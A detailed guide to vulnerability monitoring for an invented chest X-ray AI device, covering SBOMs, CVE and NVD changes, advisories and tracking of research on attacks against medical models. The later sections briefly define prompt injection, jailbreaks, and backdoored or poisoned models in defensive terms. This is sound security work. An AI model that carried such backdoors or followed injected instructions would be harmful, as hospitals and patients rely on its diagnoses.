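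Cryptographic transparency is one of the stated uses of CycloneDX. SPDX (2026) released a first candidate for version 3.1 in January, with new coverage of hardware and services. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) lists "SPDX Vetted Crypto" among the additions. The candidate was for testing, so a manufacturer should check the final specification before relying on these additions.

With the list of installed versions, the manufacturer can match this information to individual hospitals. Suppose 90 hospitals run version 1.0, 170 run version 1.1 and 140 run version 2.0. The SBOMs for versions 1.0 and 1.1 list Unpix, so the October flaw concerns 260 hospitals. The manufacturer needs to keep all three SBOMs because hospitals still run all three versions.

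Each hospital's entry should also show when and how someone confirmed the version. A delivery record only proves that the manufacturer sent an update. A service engineer's check or a report from the server is better evidence that the hospital installed it.

### How lists fail

Nested dependencies are easy to miss. Suppose the developers of version 1.0 did not choose Unpix themselves but installed a DICOM toolkit that includes a copy. An SBOM that lists the toolkit but not its dependencies will omit Unpix. CISA's new baseline covers components at every depth, but the 2021 baseline required only the top level, so an SBOM that met it may omit Unpix. Developers also sometimes copy code from another project into their own. CISA recommends recording such code as a modified copy of the original project, so that an analyst can find its flaws.

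The IPnet flaws of 2019 showed that an unlisted component can be hidden inside other software in a device. IPnet is third-party software that handles communication between computers. The American Hospital Association's *FDA alerts providers, others to medical device cyber vulnerability* reported that IPnet was part of several operating systems and might be in a wide range of medical devices. A remote attacker might use the flaws to take control of a device or stop it from working. A manufacturer that bought one of these operating systems could have sold devices containing IPnet for years without knowing it. If the manufacturer's component list named only the operating system, a search for "IPnet" would have found nothing, and the manufacturer would have had to ask its supplier. The FDA had received no reports of harm from the flaws when it issued its warning.

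Automatic tools don't remove this problem. TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* describes a 2023 study that ran six SBOM tools on 26 open-source Java projects. The study found that the tools could produce different dependency lists for the same project. This result may not hold for current tools or other programming languages. Still, it would be sensible to run two tools on the invented device and investigate every difference. CISA's baseline doesn't cover checking whether an SBOM is complete. A digital signature on the SBOM only confirms who signed it and that nobody has altered it since.

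Packages also change names. If new maintainers rename Unpix, future vulnerability entries may use the new name while the SBOM for version 1.1 keeps the old one. CISA's format allows several names and identifiers for one component, but someone has to notice the change and add the new name.

If a hospital's technicians update the Linux server without telling the manufacturer, the analyst may investigate a flaw that the update has already fixed, or miss one that it introduced. Scanning a sample of installed servers, or comparing their file hashes with those in the SBOM, would reveal such differences.

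A list of peripherals is harder to keep up to date because customers choose them. Elnawawy and colleagues report that the diabetes app Dreamed Advisor Pro works with nine models of continuous glucose monitor and every approved ordinary glucose meter. Its manufacturer could list the compatible devices but would have to ask customers which ones they use. Even a correct product name may not be detailed enough. The researchers found no known flaws in the IDx-DR camera itself, so an entry naming only the camera would have missed the flaws in its Windows 7 computer.

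### What manufacturers, hospitals and outsiders can find out

No single analyst can see everything on the list.

| Information | Manufacturer | Hospital | Outside analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software components | Build records and suppliers' SBOMs | The device's SBOM, if the manufacturer shares it | Whatever the manufacturer publishes |
| Model | Full details, except for parts obtained from others | The manufacturer's description | Public summaries and guesses |
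| Peripherals | Compatibility conditions and customers' reports | The actual equipment and its settings | Lists of compatible products |
| Installed version | Delivery and service records | The version on its own server | Usually nothing |

Mitra and colleagues expect a manufacturer's own analyst to get technical details easily from the designers. They warn that the manufacturer may refuse to give them to an outsider, either because it doesn't want to spend time on questions about peripherals or because it considers the learning method confidential. An outsider can often identify compatible peripherals from FDA documents, product pages and collections such as Tidepool's, which covers diabetes equipment, but the learning method is much harder to find.

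The group's own tables show how uncertain such research can be. For the diabetes product WellDoc BlueStar, the 20-device version lists a convolutional neural network. The 15-device version lists gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, and marks it as a guess. These models are so different that an attack designed for one may not work on the other. Automated extraction can speed up the search for such details, but it can't find what the manufacturer never published.

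A hospital can best identify the X-ray machines and PACS that feed the invented device, but without the SBOM it is unlikely to know that the DICOM receiver contains Unpix. The manufacturer knows the device's components but is unlikely to know which equipment each hospital connects to it. It could therefore send each hospital the SBOM for the installed version and ask in return for the models, software versions and network connections of the peripherals. An outside analyst who has neither list should label any guesses, so that nobody later mistakes them for confirmed components.

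## Watching vulnerability databases and security advisories

An analyst with a complete list of components still has to find out which of them have new flaws. No single source covers the whole device. A flaw in the server's Linux kernel, one in Unpix and one in a hospital's X-ray machine may each become public in a different place. Most sources use CVE identifiers, however, so it makes sense to start with the CVE list and add other sources for the flaws it omits.

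### The CVE list

A flaw gets its identifier from a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), often the maker of the affected software or a security research group. The MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit, maintains the CVE list with government sponsorship. Each entry describes the type of flaw, the vendor and the affected code, according to *CVEs and the NVD Process*, a guide from NIST, the US standards institute that runs the NVD. Anyone can search the list on the CVE website or download all of it.

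A CVE Numbering Authority may reserve an identifier while it works out the details, so an analyst can come across a CVE number in a forum or a patch note before any details are published. That number belongs in the vulnerability record with a date for checking it again. So does an entry labeled "disputed", which means that the vendor or another authority contests the flaw, not necessarily that anyone has shown the device to be safe.

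The CVE list covers flaws in specific code. A new way to deceive convolutional neural networks will normally get no entry, because it isn't tied to a vendor or to faulty lines of code. An analyst who watches only CVEs will therefore miss most model weaknesses.

The CVE program nearly lost its funding in 2025, and critics called it a single point of failure (O'Flaherty, 2026, *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*). In September 2026, CISA published a plan to improve the program's records, with changes to governance, participation, data infrastructure and content. Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, found experts who liked the aims but doubted the plan. Tom Alrich, who leads an OWASP group on identifiers for commercial software, objected that it would do nothing about the large and growing share of new records that lack a machine-readable software identifier. Without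 one, software can't reliably match a record to an SBOM.

Other changes are less settled. In June, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a plan to write CISA's role into law through the annual defence bill. Between April and July, the CVE Program ran a pilot in which selected suppliers could add their own information to CVE records (*CVE Announce*, 2026). If the pilot became permanent, a PACS maker might be able to state in the record of a library's flaw whether its own product is affected, so the analyst would not have to write to the maker to ask.

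### What changed at the NVD in April 2026

The NVD copies new CVE entries, typically within an hour of publication. Its main value used to be enrichment, meaning that NIST's analysts added a severity score, the type of flaw and the names of the affected products. Many scanners depend on those product names, which follow the CPE scheme.

The work outgrew the staff. NIST (2026) reported that submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its analysts enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. Since 15 April 2026, NIST has therefore given priority to:

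- CVEs in CISA's KEV catalog of exploited flaws, with a target of one business day after CISA adds them;
- CVEs in software that the US federal government uses;
- CVEs in "critical software" as a 2021 presidential order defines it.

Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* lists operating systems, web browsers and remote access tools among the categories of critical software, so NIST should still enrich many flaws in the invented device's Linux system. Libraries qualify only when a product in another category contains them and needs them to work. No category covers medical devices or medical imaging software.

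All other CVEs stay in the NVD with the status "Not Scheduled". NIST has no date for enriching them, but anyone can request a particular one by email, and NIST will schedule it as resources allow. The status reflects NIST's view of the risk to the country as a whole, so a flaw in a library that only a few makers of imaging software use could matter a great deal to them and still be "Not Scheduled".

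NIST gave the same status to the unenriched CVEs that had entered the NVD before 1 March 2026. This backlog dates from early 2024, so the gap also affects old components. Jericho (2026), in *The NVD Shell Game & Schrödinger’s Enriched Vulnerability*, compared the NVD's statistics from 14 and 17 April and complained that the large "Awaiting Analysis" category had vanished overnight because of new labels. NIST had announced the reclassification, so it hardly concealed anything, but as Jericho's comparison shows, a shorter queue on the NVD's dashboard doesn't mean analysts have examined those flaws.

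NIST's reported speed also needs careful reading. *Two Months In*, an assessment of the cutbacks, gives a median time to analysis of more than ten days in January and less than two in June. These figures cover only the CVEs that NIST has finished analyzing, so they exclude those still waiting and those it never scheduled.

NIST no longer routinely adds its own severity score to an enriched entry if the CNA has supplied one, so the only score may come from the company that made the faulty software. NIST also now reanalyses a modified CVE only if it knows that the change materially affects the enrichment data. When a vendor widens the range of affected versions, the analyst should therefore compare the vendor's range with the NVD's.

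### A clean scan of an affected device

Suppose the maintainers of Unpix publish their patch and a CVE entry on Monday 12 October. (The dates and the scanner are invented, like the library.) The entry's text names Unpix and gives the affected versions, but the entry has no CPE name. Within about an hour it is in the NVD. NIST finds that nobody has reported attacks, that no federal agency is known to use Unpix, and that Unpix isn't critical software. NIST therefore marks the CVE "Not Scheduled", and the entry still has no CPE name.

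That night the manufacturer's scanner searches the NVD for every CVE whose product name matches Unpix 2.3.1. It finds no matches, so it reports no findings for versions 1.0 and 1.1. Yet 260 hospitals are running a vulnerable image library, even though the SBOM is correct, the NVD lists the flaw, and the scanner works as designed.

The scanner might not alert the manufacturer to the flaw until someone has exploited it in an attack on somebody else and CISA has added it to the KEV catalog, because NIST would then attach a product name.

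The main remedy is to search by package as well as by CPE name. A database of open-source packages can match `pkg:pypi/unpix` and version 2.3.1 directly, without any help from NIST. The analyst should also:

1. search the text of new CVE entries for the name of each component, including old names and common spellings;
2. have the scanner report "no product data" separately from "no known flaws";
3. run the search again over CVEs from 2024 onwards, since the old backlog may include flaws in the libraries of version 1.0;
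4. email NIST to request enrichment, without waiting for the answer;
5. add a component with a known unenriched flaw to a test SBOM and check each week that the scanner finds it.

The last step takes little effort and would have exposed the problem in April. A script can do the third step, but the NVD uses different labels on its website and in its API, the interface through which programs query the database. In a table that NIST (2022) updated in April, "Not Scheduled" on the website corresponds to "Deferred" in the API, so a script that searches the API for "Not Scheduled" will find nothing.

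### OSV and GitHub advisories

OSV is a free database of flaws in open-source software, which Google started in 2021. It collects advisories from many places, including GitHub, the Python community and Linux distributors, and stores them in one format. A program sends it a package name and version and receives the known flaws. This suits the invented device well, since PyTorch, Unpix and most of the smaller libraries are Python packages. New advisories usually reach OSV soon after the original publishers release them, but OSV can't return a flaw that none of those publishers has recorded. It is also little use for an X-ray machine or a commercial PACS.

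The GitHub Advisory Database is one of OSV's main sources. Maintainers can publish an advisory there when they release a patch, sometimes before a CVE exists. Each advisory has an identifier beginning with GHSA. GitHub's staff review some advisories and link them to exact packages and versions. Others are unreviewed copies of NVD entries with no such link, and GitHub doesn't send automatic alerts for them. If Unpix's maintainers never wrote an advisory, the October flaw might exist on GitHub only as an unreviewed copy, and a package search would miss it just as the CPE search did. Searching CVE text is slower and produces more false matches, but it can find a flaw like this one.

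For the Linux system, the distributor's security notices are the best source. They give the package version that contains each fix, which prevents false matches. The kernel has a great many entries. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset built from the CVE list, notes that the Linux project became a CVE Numbering Authority in February 2024 and then began assigning CVEs to thousands of bug fixes.

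### The KEV catalog and the EU database

CISA started the KEV catalog in 2021. To be listed, a flaw needs a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of an attack and a clear remedy, such as a patch. Anyone can download the catalog as a small file and compare it with the CVEs in the vulnerability record.

CISA can add a flaw to its catalog soon after disclosure. On 25 November 2026, according to The Hacker News, it added ten, including five in the communications product Mitel MiCollab that had become public only the week before. But it also adds old ones. In June, according to a feed at Cal Poly, a California university, it added CVE-2022-0492, a Linux kernel flaw with an identifier from 2022. An analyst who had closed that entry four years earlier because nobody was attacking the flaw would have to reopen it. Analysts therefore need to compare each new version of the catalog with their whole record,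 including closed entries.

Absence from the catalog is weak evidence of safety. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a separate catalog kept by VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, had 1,363 entries for 2026 by mid-November. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws between January and August. The extra months can't explain a gap that large, so the two probably use different standards of evidence or observe different parts of the internet.

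In June, CISA (2026) changed how federal agencies must use the catalog. Its directive BOD 26-04 requires them to weigh a flaw's presence in the catalog together with how exposed the system is, how easily an attack could be automated and how much damage it could do. The directive doesn't bind device manufacturers. But the law firm alert *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) reports that CISA has told agencies to review their contracts with companies that support or operate their systems. A manufacturer that sells to federal hospitals may therefore face similar terms in its contracts.

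CISA also discontinued its weekly vulnerability bulletin on 28 September (Kovacs, 2026, *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot*). A monitoring plan that still lists the bulletin as a source needs correcting, and an auditor could check this quickly.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened the European Union Vulnerability Database in May 2025. It combines CVE entries with information from vendors and national response teams, gives each flaw a European identifier beside the CVE number, and has separate views for critical flaws, exploited flaws and those that European teams are coordinating. Much of its content repeats the CVE list, so an analyst in the United States would use it mainly as a second source on exploitation and as a fallback if the American services failed. ENISA told Help Net Security in April that it was becoming a top-level authority within the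 CVE program while also building up European services.

### Advisories about medical equipment

General databases are weak on peripherals, because an analyst can learn little from the name of a small software component about which X-ray machines contain it. CISA's medical advisories, whose identifiers begin with ICSMA, are organized by product and normally give the affected versions, possible consequences, severity and the manufacturer's remedy. They omit flaws that nobody reported to CISA, and because CISA usually coordinates publication with the manufacturer, an advisory may appear months after someone found the flaw. The advisories are also available in CSAF, a standard machine-readable format, and CERT@VDE, a German industrial security service, republishes CISA's advisories with links to the CSAF files.

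Manufacturers' own bulletins often contain more detail, such as the exact build number or which optional module a customer must have to be at risk. They are also the most scattered source, because the maker of the invented device would have to follow a separate page for every brand of X-ray machine and PACS that its hospitals use. Some manufacturers show bulletins only to their customers, so a hospital may see a warning that the device's maker can't. The maker could ask hospitals to forward bulletins about equipment that sends images to the device, and offer a named contact to receive them.

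The FDA issues safety communications about security only for a small number of serious problems. In January 2025, for example, it warned that patient monitors from the Chinese company Contec contained a backdoor. These warnings explain the risk to patients, which a CVE entry rarely does, but they are too infrequent to rely on for routine monitoring.

Health-ISAC is a membership organization in which hospitals, manufacturers and other health companies share warnings. Members may hear about attacks before public sources report them, but some alerts come with limits on further sharing. An analyst should record the date of a restricted alert and the decision it led to, but store the restricted details separately. Analysts without membership see only the public bulletins.

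### How many new entries there are

Nobody can read every new vulnerability entry by hand. Epoch AI's monthly figures add up to 47,801 CVEs in 2025 and 106,057 in the first eleven months of 2026. November 2026 alone had 17,223, up from 3,009 in November 2025. At that month's rate of about 574 a day, an analyst who gave each entry two minutes would need 19 hours a day.

Other counts differ slightly. According to Cornelißen, VulnCheck had 100,222 for the year on the afternoon of 13 November, while the tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning. These differences are too small to affect anyone's planning. CVE.ICU's total for 2025 is 48,150. Forecasts for 2026 have been far too low. In *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, jgamblin (2026) projected 65,632 for the whole year, a number the list passed in September. That month CISA's plan cited a forecast of 96,000, which the list had passed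 by mid-November.

It is harder to establish how much of the growth comes from AI. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of it to AI-assisted searching. However, *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that VulnCheck could trace only 1,061 flaws to AI in the first half of 2026. That is about 3% of the 34,903 flaws that Epoch AI counts for those months. Bressers could still be right if most finders don't mention their tools, but his claim would then be an informed estimate that the traced cases can't confirm.

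The timing supports Bressers. Epoch AI notes a large jump in reports around Anthropic's April announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find vulnerabilities on its own. Vulnerability reports across GitHub had already risen fourfold between January and March compared with the previous 90 days, according to Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026), and no single reporter accounted for more than about 3% of them. That pattern would fit many people acquiring the same kind of tool at once. Part of the growth has more routine causes, though. According to the mid-year forecast, its total depended on GitHub continuing to add older flaws to the list and on VulnCheck continuing to issue its own entries.

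*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how quickly people find and exploit flaws, and which types they find. Disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news report on the study. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of the flaws AI discovered let an attacker run code remotely. Google's researchers suggest that attackers may be using AI to compare patched and unpatched software, which would shorten the time between a patch and the first attack.

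Attackers still exploit only a small share of published flaws. VulnCheck puts that share at about 1.4%, roughly the same as before the surge, and attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws it traced to AI. But the total number of published flaws has doubled, so the number exploited has doubled too, and attackers are moving faster. The median time from publication to exploitation in VulnCheck's data fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

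### Flaws in machine-learning and imaging software

Much machine-learning software started in research, where people freely exchange files and run one another's code. A hospital server has to be more careful. These four cases all have CVE entries and fixes:

| Software | CVE | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | CVE-2025-32434 | 2.5.1 and earlier | 2.6.0 |
| MONAI | CVE-2025-58755, CVE-2025-58756, CVE-2025-58757 | 1.5.0 and earlier | 1.5.1 |
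| NVIDIA Triton Inference Server | CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320, CVE-2025-23334 | Before 25.07 | 25.07 |
| MicroDicom DICOM Viewer | CVE-2025-35975, CVE-2025-36521 | 2025.1 and earlier | 2025.2 |

The PyTorch flaw affects a setting that restricts what a model file can do when a program opens it. Developers relied on this setting to open files they didn't fully trust, but according to the CVE entry of April 2025, a malicious file could run code even with the setting on. The manufacturer of the invented device submitted version 2.0 in 2024, before PyTorch 2.6.0 existed, so unless it has updated PyTorch since, all three versions of the device contain an affected release. If the analyst once recorded "unsafe model files: acceptable, because the restricted setting is on", that reason no longer holds and the analyst needs to reconsider the decision.

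PyTorch 2.6.0, which fixed the flaw, came out in January 2025, almost three months before the CVE entry. A manufacturer that kept PyTorch current would have had the fix before the public knew about the flaw.

MONAI is an open-source toolkit for building medical imaging models on top of PyTorch. Its three flaws, published in September 2025, involve unpacking archives and loading files unsafely. The CVE entries initially listed no known fixed version, but version 1.5.1 followed later that month, so an analyst who wrote "no fix available" and never rechecked the entries would have left a false statement in the record. Developers may also use MONAI to train a model without including MONAI in the device. The device's SBOM would then omit it, but an attacker who broke into the training computer could still alter the model, so the manufacturer also needs a list of its development software.

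NVIDIA's Triton is an inference server, a program that runs models and answers requests from other software. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that an attacker could combine three flaws in Triton to take over the server over the network without logging in. NVIDIA published its bulletin in August 2025. The invented device runs its model directly in PyTorch and does not include Triton, so the analyst can close the entry and give that as the reason. A one-line entry is still worth writing because it saves the next analyst from repeating the check when a hospital asks.

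MicroDicom is a free program for viewing medical images on Windows. CISA covered its flaws in a medical advisory in May 2025. If a user opened a malformed DICOM file, the file could corrupt the program's memory and possibly run code. This matters to the invented device only if a hospital has the viewer on a computer that can reach the server or the PACS, so the manufacturer would have to ask each hospital whether it does.

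None of the four cases proves that anyone attacked a medical device, but attackers have exploited software from the wider AI field. According to a listing on the social network home.social, CISA added CVE-2026-42208, a flaw in LiteLLM, to the KEV catalog. LiteLLM passes requests from other software to hosted language models, and version 3.0 of the invented device might use a similar program for its one-line summaries.

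### Warnings that carry no CVE

Some findings become public without a CVE identifier. Since 26 October 2026, curl, a widely used library for transferring data, has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public postings on GitHub, according to Cornelißen. The project made the change because of a wave of reports, many from people using AI tools. Anyone can now read about such a flaw before the maintainers have assessed it or assigned it a CVE. For the few components that face the network, it is therefore worth following the project's own pages as well as the databases.

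A more serious warning came on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses have always existed because they lie in the underlying mathematics. The companies reported them to the US government, but did not name any algorithm and are withholding their methods. They said the findings do not immediately threaten the public or affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms based on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027.

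The statement has no matching CVE, affected version or patch, so a scanner will report nothing, and an analyst who records only CVEs would have nowhere to put it. The older public-key algorithms are the obvious candidates because the post-quantum standards are meant to replace them, but the statement doesn't confirm this, so an analyst should not mark any particular algorithm as broken.

The list of cryptographic algorithms makes a useful entry possible all the same. For the invented device, it might read as follows (the answers and the review date are invented):

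| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and source | 5 December 2026, joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Identifier | None |
| Affected algorithm | Not disclosed |
| Where the device could be exposed | Image connections, staff logins, update signatures |
| Decision | Open; no change to installed devices yet |
| Next steps | Ask suppliers for their dates for moving to post-quantum algorithms; check whether version 2.0 can accept a new type of update signature |
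| Review | When anyone names an algorithm, and by 8 January 2027 at the latest |

The question about update signatures comes first because the answer may take longest to act on. If installed devices accept only one type of signature, the manufacturer has to send them an update that adds support for a new one while the old type is still trustworthy. A weakness in the old type may not get a CVE identifier until after that point. The CVE entry for the weakness of MD5, an old hash algorithm, followed years of published research.

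### How often to check

The manufacturer has to justify the intervals it chooses. A monthly check may be too slow because, although the median time to exploitation is 80 days, some flaws are attacked much sooner. After BeyondTrust's remote access software was found toQ have a flaw, disclosed in February, Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days and five more within a week. According to Cornelißen, the security company CrowdStrike observed that 88% of attacks for which a public demonstration existed began within 48 hours of the demonstration's release. Daily automated checks take little effort, so there is little reason to run them less often. Staff have less time to spare and should spend it on the sources that software can't check automatically.

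Every check should produce a record of the date, the source, the SBOM versions and the number of results, even when it finds nothing. Otherwise an auditor can't distinguish a week with no results from a week in which the script had stopped running. New CVEs now appear so often that a sudden run of zeros deserves investigation.

The intervals below are suggestions for the invented device. A product that never touches a hospital network could justify longer ones.

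| Source | Best used for | What it misses | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE list | Text search for every component and peripheral | Most model weaknesses; flaws without an identifier | Daily, automated |
| NVD | CPE matches for Linux and commercial products | Product names for "Not Scheduled" CVEs | Daily, automated; test the scanner weekly |
| OSV and GitHub advisories | Package matches for PyTorch, Unpix and other libraries | Commercial products; advisories nobody has linked to a package | Daily, automated |
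| Linux distributor's notices | Fixed package versions for the server | Software the distributor doesn't supply | Daily, automated |
| KEV catalog | Known attacks, compared with open and closed entries | Attacks CISA hasn't confirmed; flaws without a CVE | Daily, automated |
| EU vulnerability database | A second view of exploitation; a fallback | Little of its own on most components | Weekly |
| CISA medical advisories | X-ray machines, PACS and viewers | Flaws nobody reported to CISA | Email alerts, with a weekly check |
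| Manufacturers' bulletins | Exact models and builds of peripherals | Bulletins open only to customers | Email alerts, with a monthly check of each page |
| FDA safety communications | Serious risks to patients | Nearly all routine flaws | Email alerts, with a weekly check |
| Health-ISAC | Early warnings from other members | Whatever members don't share | As alerts arrive |
| Project pages and security news | Warnings without a CVE | Anything the reader overlooks | Weekly, by a person |

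## Tracking research on attacks against medical models

Because the CVE list omits most model weaknesses, the analyst also has to search the research literature and decide which papers belong in the vulnerability record.

### Why few model weaknesses receive a CVE

The main obstacle to tracking this research with CVE identifiers is that the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product, whereas research on models is mostly about methods. A method might work on every version of a hundred products, or on none. Researchers also usually train their own model or download a public one instead of testing a product, and the rules advise against assigning identifiers for products that were never publicly available.

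NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* also argues that CVEs exist to track separate, fixable weaknesses. A manufacturer can't patch a network's general susceptibility to altered images the way it patches Unpix. The CVE rules only partly support this argument, because they direct CVE Numbering Authorities to assign identifiers whether or not a fix exists, and not to refuse a flaw merely because it involves AI.

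NVIDIA's better argument is about whether an identifier would help users of a particular model find and fix a problem, or would only repeat that all such models are open to attack. It compares the model to a database that answers a malicious query as designed, where the fault lies in the application that let the query through. The comparison only partly fits a chest X-ray device. An application can limit who sends it queries, but the device has to process every image the hospital sends, and a wrong classification is itself the harm. NVIDIA accepts one possible exception, a deliberately poisoned model, because it is a specific file that people can identify and replace.

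Some attacks on models get a CVE, but an analyst would see little of the research on these attacks in the CVE list. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025. About 0.52% of them, or roughly 670, concerned attacks on AI itself, and twice as many concerned ordinary flaws in AI software and its supply chain. The counts are approximate because the agents could misclassify entries.

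### Proposals for identifying AI flaws

The CVE Program has been working on clearer rules for when a flaw in an AI product should get a CVE, and the CVE Board (2025) discussed a draft playbook in October 2025. The working group that wrote it said most problems arise in the applications that use models. According to *No CVE, No Problem*, a blog post by the security company Zafran, the group's early view was that a prompt injection (an instruction hidden in text that a language model reads) could deserve a CVE if it exposes personal data, but generally not if it only gets past a filter.

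Companies that assign their own CVEs can be stricter. The policy OpenAI (2025) published in November excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions, and other problems with a model's behaviour. OpenAI also generally does not reserve CVEs for flaws on its own servers. If version 3.0 of the invented device used a language model rented from a company with such a policy, that company could find and fix a serious flaw without any CVE entry appearing. The notice clause in the manufacturer's contract should therefore cover security flaws as well as changes to the model.

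Another change could make broad findings harder to identify. In September, the CVE Board (2026) planned to require one vulnerability per CVE, rather than just recommend it. The existing rules also recommend separate identifiers for products that do not share the vulnerable code. So an attack that worked on 50 chest X-ray products, each with its own network, would seem to need 50 identifiers, and someone would have to test each product.

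Other groups have proposed systems designed for AI:

- *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) proposes a separate database in which each entry has an "AI-CVE ID" and names the affected model.
- The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a severity rating for jailbreaks, according to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The rating considers what an attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use, but doesn't identify individual flaws.
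- The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of flaw instead of individual ones, which suits model weaknesses better. CWE's *News & Events* (2026) announced in September that version 5.0 will be able to show at which stage of an AI system's development a weakness arises.
- Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, built a reporting form that can send one machine-readable report to several AI developers and incident databases.

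Longpre and colleagues designed the form after comparing 12 existing reporting systems, which had between 7 and 53 fields. They found that organizations rarely pass on reports of AI flaws to others whose systems may have the same flaw. The maker of the invented device therefore shouldn't assume that the publisher of its pretrained base will warn it about flaws.

None of these proposals gives the analyst an identifier that everyone recognizes. For now, the manufacturer can assign its own numbers to the entries, such as "MW-2026-07" for the seventh model weakness of 2026, and record the paper's title, date and version beside each number.

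### Where findings appear

The literature on attacks against medical models is small enough for one person to follow. *SoK*, a review by Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024, revised December 2026), covers 109 studies that tested an attack or a defence on health data. It estimates that roughly 10 to 20 papers are published a year. About 39% of the studies concern evasion and about 36% diagnosis from images, so the invented device falls in the best-studied area. Only about 7% concern attacks that slow or disable a model, so finding few papers on such attacks is weak evidence of safety.

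No single index contains all of these papers. Chang and colleagues searched security conferences, machine-learning conferences and medical journals, then used Google Scholar to find work published elsewhere. Preprints on arXiv usually appear first, but their content can change. For example, the current version of the review includes tests of GPT-5.1, which did not exist in 2024, so an analyst who read only the original would have missed them. PubMed is better for medical journals, which security researchers may overlook, although peer review often delays their papers by months.

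Several reference works help an analyst understand what a paper describes. MITRE ATLAS catalogs the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, consider it more suitable for routine security work than general guidelines, because security teams can combine it with their other threat feeds. NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2, sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access. An analyst can use its 2025 edition to give the same attack the same name throughout the record. ENISA's *Cybersecurity and Privacy in AI* (2023) works through the threats to an imagined model that looks for osteoporosis on X-rays. It is old, but few documents have an example closer to the invented device.

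The databases of AI flaws are much less complete than the CVE list. Krawczyk and colleagues found 40 public vulnerability entries in the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), all from 2022 and 2023, and ten reports, two of them from 2025. The AI Incident Database is far more active. By March 2026 it held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Its contributors often leave optional fields empty, including those for the affected sector and the attacker's intent, so searching the full text is less likely to miss relevant incidents than filtering by these fields.

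The intervals in this table are suggestions.

| Source | Best used for | How often it changes | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | The earliest notice of new attacks | Every working day | Weekly |
| PubMed | Studies in medical journals | Daily | Monthly |
| Security and machine-learning conferences | Attacks that other experts have reviewed | Usually once a year each | After each conference |
| MITRE ATLAS | Techniques and examples of their use | In irregular releases | Quarterly |
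| NIST AI 100-2 | Consistent names for attacks | Only with a new edition | Yearly |
| AVID | Flaws in named public models | Rarely | Quarterly |
| AI Incident Database | Harm that people have reported | Continually | Monthly |

### A search for the invented device

The analyst takes search terms from the list of the device's contents. Suppose the manufacturer started from the public image model DenseNet-121, a widely used convolutional network. The analyst combines each set of terms below with the same list of attacks: `adversarial OR evasion OR poisoning OR backdoor OR "model inversion" OR "model extraction"`.

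| Query by | Terms | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Task | `pneumothorax OR "collapsed lung"` | Attacks on the same diagnosis |
| Image type | `"chest X-ray" OR "chest radiograph" OR CXR` | Attacks on other diagnoses from the same images |
| Model family | `("convolutional neural network" OR CNN) AND medical` | Methods that may work on any similar network |
| Pretrained base | `"DenseNet-121" OR DenseNet121` | Defects that the device may have inherited |

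The task query will return the fewest papers and the model family query the most. The query for the pretrained base is easy to forget because its results may not mention medicine. If someone found a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes a model make mistakes) in a popular DenseNet-121 file, the paper reporting it might discuss only photographs of animals and road signs.

A search for "adversarial" also returns papers on generative adversarial networks, a technique for producing artificial images. Some researchers use these networks to make attack images, so the analyst should sort the results by hand or with software rather than exclude the phrase. Version 3.0 uses a language model, so it needs an additional query, such as `"prompt injection" AND (medical OR clinical OR radiology)`.

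The initial search should go back about ten years, the period that Chang and colleagues covered. Later searches need to cover only new or revised papers, unless the manufacturer changes the model. For each relevant paper, the analyst should also look through the works it cites and the works that cite it. The analyst should log each search the same way as the database checks and include the exact query so that an auditor can repeat the search.

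### Deciding whether a paper belongs in the record

Five questions are enough for a first decision:

1. **Task:** does the model in the paper do the same job as the device?
2. **Data:** did the researchers use the same type of image, from similar patients and machines?
3. **Access:** what must the attacker know or control?
4. **Size of effect:** how much worse did the model perform than it did without an attack?
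5. **Setting:** did the researchers attack a product in use, or only a model in a laboratory?

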